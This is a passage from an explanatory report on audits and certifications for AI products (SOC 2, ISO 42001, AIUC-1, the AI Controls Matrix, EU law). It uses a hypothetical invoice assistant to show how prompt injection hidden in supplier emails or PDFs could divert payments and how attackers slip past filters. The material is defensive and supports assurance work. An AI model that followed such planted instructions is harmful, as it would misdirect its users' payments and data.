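3. The auditor checks the description and judges whether the controls would meet the criteria if they worked. A Type I report stops here and applies to a single date.
4. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor questions staff, watches them work, inspects records and settings, and sometimes repeats a control to see if the result is the same.
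5. The auditor gives an opinion. An unqualified, or "clean", opinion means that the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. A qualified opinion names an exception to that, and an adverse opinion means the problems are widespread.

A Type II report also lists each test and its result. An auditor can give a clean opinion despite several failed tests if they decide the failures don't matter enough to change the conclusion, so a buyer should read the test results as well as the opinion.

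The description can also exclude important controls from the examination. The vendor may "carve out" the model provider, in which case the auditor looks at how the vendor supervises the provider but doesn't test the provider's own controls, so the buyer needs the provider's SOC 2 report too. The description may also list controls that customers are expected to operate. If one of them is "customers check each draft payment before approving it", the customer is responsible for that check, and the auditor hasn't tested the clerk's approval.

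### What a sample can miss

Auditors test most manual controls on a sample. Suppose the vendor made 400 software changes in a year, and eight skipped the required review. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random has about a 59% chance of picking none of the eight, and would then correctly report that every sampled change had a review. An audit opinion gives reasonable assurance rather than certainty. A sample of this size is much more likely to detect a control that fails often than one that fails occasionally, but an attacker may need only one unreviewed change.

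Auditors often test an automated control just once if the company also controls changes to the software. An accounting system that rejects one unapproved payment should reject the next. This reasoning works for a permission setting but not for a filter that uses a language model to spot injections. An auditor who treats such a filter as an ordinary automated control could record a pass after it blocks a single hostile email.

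### Why auditors ask for different evidence about AI

The AICPA issued the current SOC 2 criteria in 2017 and revised the points of focus in 2022. None of the criteria is specific to AI. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, lists the criteria's five subjects, and AI isn't one of them.

An auditor can still examine prompt injection under the general criteria. A company has to identify risks to its objectives, look for vulnerabilities and test changes before release, and each of these duties could reasonably include injection. But the criteria don't specify how many attacks to try or what success rate is too high. Three auditors could therefore all give a clean opinion even if one asked for injection test results, another accepted a policy on AI use, and the third asked only for the usual access and change records.

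Suppose two vendors sell competing invoice assistants, and both have clean Type II reports.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| System described | The application, gateway library, connectors and both models | The web application and its database |
| Subjects | Security and processing integrity | Security |
| Control on changes | Staff run 300 hostile invoices before each release and stop the release if any draft has the wrong account | A second engineer approves each change |
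| What the auditor inspected | Test results for 12 releases | Approval records for 25 changes |
| Failed tests | One release had no test results | None |
| Opinion | Clean | Clean |

A buyer who only counts failed tests would prefer Vendor B, although Vendor A's report contains far more evidence about injection. Vendor A's report lists a failure because the company missed a test that Vendor B never promised to run. A company can therefore get a report with fewer failures by promising less, as long as its auditor accepts that the remaining controls meet the criteria.

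Even Vendor A's report is limited. The auditor confirmed that the company ran its tests and acted on the results, but probably didn't judge whether the 300 invoices were varied and realistic attacks. The buyer would need the test report itself to check that.

### How ISO/IEC 27001 certification works

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management, which covers the responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helps to publish the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies that seek accreditation. A buyer should check that the certificate came from an accredited body, because a company can pay an unaccredited one for a document that looks much the same.

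1. The vendor decides which teams, locations and services the certificate will cover.
2. It assesses the risks to its information and decides how to treat each one.
3. It compares its controls with a reference list of 93 in the standard's Annex A. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which names the controls it uses and gives a reason for leaving out any on the list.
4. The certification body first reviews the documents and then visits, in person or remotely, to interview staff and sample records.
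5. If the auditors find a serious failure to meet the standard, the vendor must correct it before it can get a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

An ISO 27001 certificate briefly states the organisation and scope but, unlike a SOC 2 Type II report, gives no test results. The scope might cover the vendor's offices and customer support but not the team that builds the assistant. Customers can ask for the Statement of Applicability, which is more useful than the certificate.

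The standard also requires the person responsible for each information security risk to approve the plan for treating it and accept the risk that remains. A certified vendor should therefore be able to show a record of who accepted the remaining risk of prompt injection. If the vendor's risk assessment doesn't mention injection, a good auditor could object that a product that reads strangers' emails obviously faces that risk. But the standard doesn't name injection, so a less experienced auditor may not notice the gap.

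### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organisation sets a scope, assesses its AI risks and writes a Statement of Applicability covering 38 reference controls. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect people and society. Certification follows a similar cycle of document review, audit and annual checks.

Some of the controls cover the life of an AI system, from requirements and design through testing to operation. Others cover where data comes from and how responsibilities are divided between the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. An auditor therefore has a clearer reason to ask about the embedding model or the hosted model than under ISO/IEC 27001.

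An AI management audit also has to cover much more than attacks. If its risk assessment supports this, the vendor can meet the standard while spending most of its effort on whether the assistant treats small suppliers fairly and explains its decisions, with only a short entry on hostile text. An organisation can also be certified for using AI rather than developing it, so the buyer has to check which role the certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a management system and doesn't show that a particular model resists injection.

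### Where each audit could test for these risks

The table lists the most relevant criteria and controls. The third column describes evidence an auditor could ask for about the invoice assistant, which is often more than the auditor has to ask for.

| Criterion or control | Subject | Evidence an auditor could request | Does it require a test of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC6.1 and CC6.3 | Access | Proof that the accounting connector can draft payments but not send them | No |
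| SOC 2, CC6.8 | Unauthorised or malicious software | A lock file, and an attempt to install an altered package | No |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Changes | Injection tests repeated after a change of model or system prompt | Changes need testing, but the company chooses the tests |
| SOC 2, CC9.2 | Vendors and business partners | Reviews of the model provider and of the connectors' makers | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001, A.5.19 to A.5.22 | Suppliers | Contract terms on model changes, and records of how the vendor followed up change notices | No |
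| ISO/IEC 27001, A.8.25 to A.8.29 | Secure development | Hostile invoices among the tests before release | Security testing is required, but not injection testing |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4 | Verification and validation of AI systems | An injection test with a stated pass mark | The organisation must define how it tests the system, but can choose what to test |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.6 | Operation and monitoring | Weekly test results that could reveal a changed model | No particular test |
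| ISO/IEC 42001, A.7.5 | Origin of data | Records of where fine-tuning data came from | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.10.3 | Suppliers | Checks on the publisher of the embedding model | No |

The ISO entries apply only if the organisation has included those controls. A software company would struggle to justify leaving out secure development, but it could argue that it doesn't need some of the data controls because it doesn't train models.

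None of the ten rows requires a prompt injection test. Supply-chain risk fits these audits better, because a company can limit much of it with measures that leave records, such as approving suppliers, locking versions and replacing credentials. TechInformed cites a 2023 discussion in which the AICPA pointed to CC9.2 as a way to report inadequate vendor management. But a company may leave an open-source library off its vendor list, because there is no contract and often no one to send a questionnaire to. The auditor then has to look for the library under the requirements on malicious software or changes.

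### The AICPA's warnings about "fast and easy" reports

Relying on an audit assumes that the auditor did the necessary work. In 2026 the AICPA repeatedly warned that some auditors might not be doing enough.

Many companies now prepare for SOC 2 with software that connects to their systems and collects evidence automatically. Auditors accept that this saves time, since a client no longer has to send dozens of screenshots. But the dozens of companies that now sell this software also advertise results in weeks or even hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't issue a report, so they refer customers to firms that can, often small ones. Journal of Accountancy reports that marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

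Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said there were signs that speed "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". Terry O'Brien, another member, described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo. A rushed auditor may also rely too heavily on the client's own answers. For the invoice assistant, the auditor would then record the vendor's claim that a person approves every payment, but wouldn't check any payment records.

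Linton and O'Brien work for firms that sell slower and usually more expensive examinations, so they have a commercial reason to criticise cheaper competitors. The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. The article gives no count of deficient reports, so it doesn't show how common they are. But the concern about copied reports is easier to check than the one about speed, because anyone with several reports from the same auditor can compare them.

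The AICPA has since told its peer reviewers to make that comparison. In a peer review, outside accountants inspect a selection of a firm's completed work, generally every three years. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a May 2026 alert warned reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal these problems. If the timelines look unreasonably short or there are other signs of risk, a reviewer may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't respond to each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it falls materially short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its finished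 work.

From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the people leading scheduled reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work. These measures should make copied reports riskier for the firms that sign them. They won't help a buyer who must decide this month on a report whose auditor isn't due for review for two years. Comparing five reports also wouldn't expose a tailored report that left out the customer's main risk, such as a connector that can send payments.

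The AICPA has also described how deals between auditors and software companies can threaten an auditor's independence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* gives several examples:

- The software company sells a package that includes the audit, and sets the audit fee.
- It sends the auditor a large share of the auditor's clients.
- It sets a fixed deadline without regard to how much work the auditor thinks is necessary.
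- It makes the auditor pay for access to evidence.

An auditor who can't reduce a significant threat of this kind to an acceptable level has to turn down the work or stop. A SOC 2 report doesn't normally include the commercial terms between the auditor and the software company, so the customer has to ask who chose the auditor, who set the fee and how long the work took.

### The allegations against Delve

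The dispute over Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, involves many of the problems the AICPA warns about. Two MIT students dropped out in 2023 to build the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's customers accused it of helping companies fake compliance (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The writer drew on the experience of several customers and on a spreadsheet of confidential reports that had been publicly accessible.

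These are the main allegations, which no court has established:

- Delve wrote auditors' tests and conclusions before the auditors had reviewed any evidence, and the auditors signed them.
- Of 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked material, 493 were almost identical, down to the same grammatical errors, according to the summary by Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*.
- The software offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, along with default risk assessments.
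- A customer could publish a web page listing its security measures as soon as it first logged in. The writer's own page listed a penetration test that the company had never had.

The writer's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 but paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the rest was free, the penetration test cost only $30 an hour, so the price alone should have made the company suspicious. The writer concedes that there were red flags and that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. If the account is true, at least one customer shared responsibility for misleading its own customers.

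Some of the allegations are easier to check than others. DeepDelver published links to the leaked reports, so other people can compare the wording. Identical wording doesn't prove that nobody did any testing, because an auditor could examine each company and then describe the work in boilerplate. An investigator would need the auditors' working papers to find out. Even if the auditors had looked at some evidence, identical risk assessments, samples and tests would still be a serious problem under the AICPA's guidance.

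Delve denies the allegations, including that it faked evidence. According to TechInformed, it responded on 20 March that it doesn't carry out audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Independent auditors are supposed to write the opinions, but the central allegation is that Delve drafted what they signed. On 24 March, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The offer is poor evidence either way, because Delve could be correcting a problem or reassuring worried customers.

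The start-up programme Y Combinator then ended its relationship with Delve, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's chief operating officer as saying that the company would continue.

Delve is a defendant in at least one lawsuit, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*. Two people are suing Delve, the recruitment company Mercor and the company behind LiteLLM on behalf of a proposed class, after a data breach at Mercor that the company connected to the LiteLLM attack. According to ComplianceHub, the complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports and that LiteLLM used certifications obtained through Delve to reassure its users. ComplianceHub misdates the LiteLLM attack by three days, so its details need some caution, but a docket listing in Law360's *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas,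 TX)* also places the case in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas on 5 April 2026. When ComplianceHub described the case that spring, the claims were unproven and no defendant had been found liable. The case's current status can be checked on the docket under case number 6:26-cv-00143.

### What LiteLLM's badges do and don't show

When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, the LiteLLM website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported two days later that Delve had handled the certification work. The published evidence doesn't support the conclusion that a fake audit let the attackers in.

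Nobody has shown publicly that LiteLLM's own reports were false. The allegations against Delve cover hundreds of companies, which casts doubt on LiteLLM's reports but doesn't prove they were false. LiteLLM's decision to seek a new certification doesn't prove it either, although the plaintiffs in the lawsuit treat that decision as an implicit admission. A company whose customers have read about Delve would want a different report even if it believed the old one was sound.

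The LiteLLM attack doesn't prove that the audit was bad, because an auditor examines only selected controls over a past period. The weaknesses behind the attack, such as long-lived release credentials and an unpinned security scanner, were part of how the company routinely built software, so an auditor who examined the release process closely could have noticed them. But SOC 2 doesn't specifically ban long-lived credentials or require pinned versions. An honest auditor could have sampled 25 code changes, found a review for each and given a clean opinion without testing who could upload a release straight to the package registry.

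To judge whether the audit failed, someone would have to compare the release controls described in the report with those LiteLLM had during the audit period, and find out which tests the auditor ran. The audit was wrong if the report described isolated builds and short-lived credentials that didn't exist. If the report never mentioned the release process, the audit may have been genuine but of little use to anyone worried about malicious updates.

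The case does show how little a buyer can learn from a badge, which doesn't identify the auditor, the period, the system or the tests. The phrase "SOC 2 certified" is also inaccurate, since a SOC 2 examination produces an opinion rather than a certificate. Only a customer that read the full report had a chance of noticing a missing release process or text that could have described any company.

LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced the new certification effort in *LiteLLM + Vanta*. The company would use software from Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM later said in an undated post, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, that an independent auditor had validated the result.

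A buyer should check which months the new report covers, because attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. A report whose period ended in September would give no evidence about the relaxed approval rule or LiteLLM's response to the second attack. A report that covers October should describe the attack, since a SOC 2 system description has to disclose significant incidents that resulted from failed controls. The buyer could then see whether the auditor tested how LiteLLM revokes old keys.

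### The case for these audits

The supply-chain attacks on LiteLLM and Cline also support auditing companies' ordinary security. In each case, attackers used a credential that someone should have replaced, restricted or revoked. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors routinely examine who has access to what and whether that access ends when it should. An auditor who asked LiteLLM to prove that its leaked master key no longer worked could have prevented the October attack.

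Audits also make it possible to check companies that few customers could inspect themselves. If the invoice assistant has 400 customers, the vendor can't host 400 separate inspections, and a small customer has no power to demand one. In a SOC 2 examination, one auditor sees confidential records on behalf of all of them. An auditor who doesn't follow the standards also risks losing a professional licence, a risk that nobody outside the vendor takes over the answers in a security questionnaire. Jeff Cook, another member of the AICPA's working group, told Journal of Accountancy that people should report firms that don't follow the standards to the state board of accountancy.

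A vendor that takes an audit seriously can also learn from it. For example, the vendor may never have listed everyone who can publish a release until it prepared for the audit. It can benefit even if no customer reads the report, but only if the auditor is willing to find fault.

Lawyers at Jackson Lewis, writing in Workplace Privacy Report, suspect that the conduct alleged against Delve isn't typical, but say there is no way to tell how widespread it is. They advise companies to keep using SOC 2 reports but to question them. Chio accepts that a Type II report can confirm that specific controls worked during a defined period, even though Chio's company sells software for checking suppliers and so gains from doubts about SOC 2.

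A buyer can reasonably rely on a report for that much after checking the auditor, the scope and the dates. The auditor should be a licensed firm with enough staff for the number of reports it signs, and the buyer can ask for its latest peer review. The system description should cover the assistant, its connectors and the process for releasing updates. If the audit period ended months ago, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since, but the vendor writes this letter itself and no auditor has tested it. The product's model may have changed twice in those months, so the buyer should ask for the date of the last model change and the results of any tests that followed.

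## What do the AI-specific assurance schemes add?

SOC 2 and ISO auditors may ask about prompt injection, but the controls they normally work from don't require anyone to test for it. Newer schemes written for AI products address it by name. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes step-by-step instructions for auditors. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) attacks products itself before certifying them. HITRUST, whose security certifications are common in American healthcare, has drafted requirements on AI. These schemes can give a buyer better evidence about injection than an ordinary audit, but they do less about compromised libraries and connectors.

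### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix groups its controls into domains, such as application security. Each control has a short specification and a list of audit steps that vary with the company's role. The invoice assistant's vendor is an "application provider", and the company that runs its language model is a "model provider". The vendor's customer also has a role, and the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes a check on how a customer audits its employees' use of cloud-hosted AI tools.

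Companies can publish an assessment against the matrix in a public registry through the STAR for AI programme. At Level 1 a company assesses itself, and Level 2 adds an outside assessment. A Level 1 entry is therefore similar to a security questionnaire that anyone can read, so a buyer should check the level before relying on an entry.

The control closest to prompt injection is AIS-09, on input validation. It requires a company to validate, filter, modify or block hostile input in line with its own policies. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), released in June, the auditor takes six steps:

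1. Check that the vendor has clear procedures for screening input, and that they cover attacks specific to AI, including attacks in images and in several languages.
2. Verify the technical filters against those attacks, and confirm that the vendor keeps them up to date.
3. Confirm that red teams periodically attack the application with such techniques.
4. Check that the red team's reports are thorough and that the vendor acts on them.
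5. Verify that the vendor monitors how well its filters work.
6. Confirm that the vendor reviews the filters as attacks change.

An auditor who follows these steps can't accept a general policy on AI use as sufficient evidence. It is also useful that the steps mention several languages, since many of the models that Serpa and colleagues tested output the secret they held only when the conversation switched from English to another language. But the steps don't set a minimum number of attacks or a maximum success rate. Step 2 is also ambiguous, because one auditor might attack the filter while another only reads its settings.

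AIS-09 mainly concerns filters, which adaptive attackers can often get past. It also doesn't specify where testers should place the hostile text. A related control, AIS-04, mentions "input validation for user-generated prompts", which in the invoice assistant would mean the clerk's requests. An auditor who looked only at those would miss the suppliers' emails. AIS-11, on agents, is more relevant to limiting harm. Under it, the auditor checks that the vendor has formally defined what each agent may do and which services it can reach. This should reveal whether the accounting connector can send payments.

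AIS-04 also covers code from outside suppliers. The auditor checks whether the vendor scans open-source code for known vulnerabilities and has a procedure for evaluating AI development kits and plugins, and asks for sample evidence such as SBOMs. Under AIS-06, which covers deployment, the auditor checks whether the vendor pins its dependencies to fixed versions. Pinning would have helped against the malicious LiteLLM releases, but a scan for known vulnerabilities would not.

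One of the matrix's controls, AIS-07, could even make such an attack easier. It encourages companies to automate security fixes where possible, and its auditing steps mention tools that merge low-risk updates automatically. If the invoice assistant's vendor used such a tool without a waiting period, a malicious release could reach the product within minutes.

The assistant's vendor can't inspect how its model provider works, but an auditor of the provider can. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor should obtain a list of every model the provider developed or changed during the audit period and compare it with training logs. This comparison makes it harder for the provider to leave out an untested model. The auditor should then check that a sample of the models went through adversarial testing before release.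 The vendor can ask its provider whether it has had this audit, and whether the sample included the model the assistant uses.

### What HITRUST's draft requirements cover

HITRUST places its draft requirement on AI red teaming under technical compliance checking. Assessors look for a policy and evidence that the organisation dealt with the problems it found, and they consider how often it did so. The scoring instructions allow for a "written or undocumented policy", so a company may get some credit for an unwritten practice.

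Another draft requirement deals with poisoning and with inputs designed to mislead a model. HITRUST explains that an organisation must evaluate whether the models it produces need extra protection, at least twice a year and after a security incident, and carry out any measures it decides are necessary. A company could meet this requirement by documenting good reasons for doing nothing more. The requirement applies to models that an organisation produces, so it would have little bearing on the invoice assistant's vendor, which gets both of its models from others.

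### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC launched its certification for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. According to Schellman, an American audit firm, AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, and the company developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance. The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes the AI Controls Matrix, so agreement between the two is not strong evidence that independent groups reached the same conclusion.

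AIUC revises the standard during the year. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements, which AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* also explains that AIUC-accredited audit firms examine the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results.

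These are the requirements most relevant to the invoice assistant:

| Requirement | What the vendor must arrange | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Adversarial testing at least quarterly, including prompt injection | How many attacks to try, and where to place them |
| B002 and B005 | Detection and filtering of hostile input | How many attacks may get through |
| B006 | Technical limits on the services an agent can reach, with alerts | Whether to watch connectors for changed tool descriptions, which is optional |
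| D003 | Checks and limits on tool calls | Whether a person approves sensitive actions, which is optional |
| D004 | Tests of tool calls by outside experts at least every three months | The pass mark |
| E006 | Checks on the suppliers of AI models | Suppliers of other software, such as the gateway library |
| E009 | Logs of outside parties' connections and access to data | Whether anyone gets an alert about unusual access, which is optional |

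B001 and D004 are the main improvement on SOC 2 and the ISO standards because they require someone to attack the product. D004 is particularly useful for the invoice assistant, since diverting a payment requires a tool call.

AIUC-1 is weaker on the supply chain. Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures a company should take and others it may take. The optional measures include scanning software dependencies for known vulnerabilities, verifying that nobody has altered a model, and checking skills for hostile instructions. E006 requires checks on model providers, but LiteLLM isn't one. A company could therefore pass without anyone asking how it would keep out a malicious LiteLLM release.

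Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process of getting certified, which usually takes four to eight weeks once the vendor has chosen which agents to include:

1. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and set up the tests.
2. They help the vendor fix whatever is missing.
3. AIUC tests the agent with realistic attacks, including prompt injections and attempts to make it misuse its tools.
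4. An audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

Schellman was the first firm AIUC authorised to do the last step, the audit. BSI, the British standards and certification body, now offers it too, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation in November.

Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification scheme, but a vendor could change its model the day after a test and run the new one for almost three months before the next test. AIUC-1 partly covers this gap by requiring formal approval and internal testing of a new model before it goes live. For other changes, AIUC gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of what needs approval. That threshold could be too lenient for security. If the share of hostile invoices that the assistant resists fell from 99% to 91%, its score would drop by only about 8%, but attacks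 would succeed nine times as often.

AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter. AIUC recommends that banks and other financial institutions reassess the affected parts of a system after a change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. A buyer of the invoice assistant could require the same reassessment in its contract with the vendor.

### What a pass means

The requirements of AIUC-1 are public, but they don't state what share of attacks may succeed. They list the types of attack to include and let the testers choose the attack text. AIUC has a good reason to keep that text private, because vendors could otherwise train their products to resist those particular attacks. However, buyers have to trust that the attacks were varied and difficult.

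Public statements about results reveal little. KPMG (2026), one of the four largest accounting firms, announced in August that its aIQ Capture platform had gone through more than 900 technical tests for AIUC-1, covering prompt injection, invented answers, unsafe content and other problems. KPMG told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

To interpret that result, a buyer would need to know how many of the tests were injection attempts, since 30 failed attacks are much weaker evidence than 300. The tests may also have found minor vulnerabilities, and a buyer might disagree with the testers about what counts as minor, since an injection that changes the wording of a summary could be harmless at one company but expensive at another.

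Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, says that certification involves "thousands of adversarial scenarios" (Fieldguide, 2026). Fieldguide and KPMG may be counting different things, and neither company's figure shows how many distinct attacks the testers used, so the figures don't establish that Fieldguide's product went through a harder test than KPMG's.

The buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the report behind the certificate. AIUC's example of good evidence, for an agent that handles refunds, includes the pass criteria, the problems found, the retest results and the remaining risk. In AIUC's view, the institution that uses the agent should then decide whether that risk is acceptable. AIUC also says that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety.

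The same three questions apply to an assessment against the AI Controls Matrix. The steps for AIS-09 contain no pass mark, and the vendor's red team chooses the attacks. An auditor reads the red team's reports, but a buyer who sees only a registry entry does not. AIUC-1 has the advantage that the vendor doesn't design the tests of its own product.

### Who checks the certifier?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which of its tools and data to include. He also notes that the vendor chooses the audit firm and that firms compete for repeat business, which may discourage them from looking too closely. SOC 2 has the same two problems.

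The choice of scope matters because certificates now cover products similar to the invoice assistant. BlackLine says it has the first certified platform that uses AI agents for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A customer of such a platform should check that the certificate covers the agents it plans to use, and whether the tested version could send payments or only prepare them.

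Zeltser considers AIUC's own role a more serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which the companies they rated paid, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused losses. This is a reasonable argument for agents that AIUC insures. But if a certified vendor doesn't buy AIUC's insurance, a successful attack on its product may harm only AIUC's reputation. Even with insurance, AIUC would pay only for losses that the policy covers and that someone notices, and victims of an injection may not notice their losses. AIUC also earns its fees and premiums right away, while claims may come much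 later. Figures on how many certified agents are insured and how much AIUC has paid out would help show how strong the incentive is.

Schellman points out that it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the companies it assesses, which protects the independence of the audit. AIUC, however, both helps vendors fix their weaknesses and tests whether the fixes worked. This may well make a vendor's product safer, but it also gives AIUC an interest in finding that its own advice was good.

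AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's tests omit a type of attack, every certified agent may be vulnerable to it. Accrediting more audit firms won't help, since those firms don't run the tests.

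The AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2, has since backed AIUC-1. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

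The combination makes sense because SOC 2 is better suited to checking access and credentials, while AIUC-1 includes testing the agent with attacks. The AICPA's support also addresses part of Zeltser's criticism, that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's authority alone. The conflict of interest remains as long as AIUC both tests the agents and sells the insurance. Separately, the AICPA is collecting comments on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

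For now, a buyer can take an AIUC-1 certificate as useful evidence that someone other than the vendor attacked the agent. Zeltser recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, he also recommends requesting evidence from the latest quarterly test. He suggests checking for ISO/IEC 42001 certification as well.

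### The OWASP crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, can help a vendor see whether work it did for one scheme also counts towards another. It takes 51 vulnerabilities from four lists, covering risks to language models, agents and data, and maps them to controls in 25 frameworks. These include the EU AI Act, documents from NIST and ISO, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

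A reviewer still has to look at what is on the other side of each match. Three of the frameworks treat prompt injection, or the risk it creates, in very different ways:

| Framework | Closest match to prompt injection | What the match tells a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | An entry describing the attack | What to call the attack and how it works |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control A.6.2.4, on verifying and validating AI systems | That the vendor should test its system, though it chooses the tests |
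| EU AI Act | A duty to protect high-risk AI systems against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour | That the law may require protection, if it classes the product as high-risk |

These matches contain no information about the invoice assistant. Suppose its vendor gives a customer a spreadsheet that lists prompt injection next to control A.6.2.4 and marks the risk as "covered". The spreadsheet would be identical, and its mapping still correct, whether the vendor had blocked 299 of 300 hostile invoices last week, had tested three invoices two years ago on a different model, or had switched off its injection filter.

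Mappings can also make a single control look like several. The vendor might list A.6.2.4 against prompt injection, data leaks, poisoning and misinformation, because testing is relevant to all four. Its spreadsheet would have four completed rows, even if its only test had measured how accurately the assistant reads invoices.

A blank row can be more informative than a match, because an audit against a framework with no control for a vulnerability probably won't examine it, and the buyer knows to ask for other evidence. OWASP lists finding such gaps as one of the crosswalk's purposes. For rows with a match, a reviewer can add columns for the date of the last test, the version tested, the number of attacks and the result.

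## What do laws and government rules require?

Certification is optional, but a vendor must follow the law in the countries where it sells. The main EU laws on AI and software security don't mention prompt injection, but several are broad enough to cover it. Whether they apply depends on what the product does and how customers receive it. The table covers the case where customers use the invoice assistant through a browser and install nothing.

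| Rule | Does it reach the online-only assistant? | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Only if someone puts it to a high-risk use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually not | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| EU NIS2 Directive on network security | Probably, if the vendor counts as a cloud provider and isn't small | Now, through national laws | National maximum of at least €7 million or 1.4% for a medium-sized vendor |
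| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Indirectly, through contracts with financial firms | 17 January 2025 | Each country decides |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, if it handles personal data | 25 May 2018 | €10 million or 2% for failures of security or reporting |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | Now | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| UK code on AI cyber security | Yes, but it is voluntary | Published January 2025 | None |

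The percentages are shares of worldwide annual turnover, and the limit is normally whichever figure is higher. Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to smaller companies. A vendor with a turnover of €8 million would pay at most €240,000 under that Act, while its limit under the Cyber Resilience Act would be €15 million.

### Which attacks Article 15 of the AI Act covers

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness. Matching companies' invoices with contracts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't apply to the invoice assistant.

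Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker. It is a robustness problem if a smudged scan makes the assistant misread a total, and a cybersecurity problem if hidden text makes it report a false one.

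The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists the AI-specific weaknesses that a maker must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, or tampering with training data
- model poisoning, or tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

Article 15's list of attacks doesn't include prompt injection, but the list isn't exhaustive. The article also has a general requirement that systems resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". A supplier who hides instructions in a PDF is a third party with no authority over the assistant, and the instructions alter its output. Indirect injection fits this general requirement well, even if lawyers disagree about whether it counts as an adversarial example.

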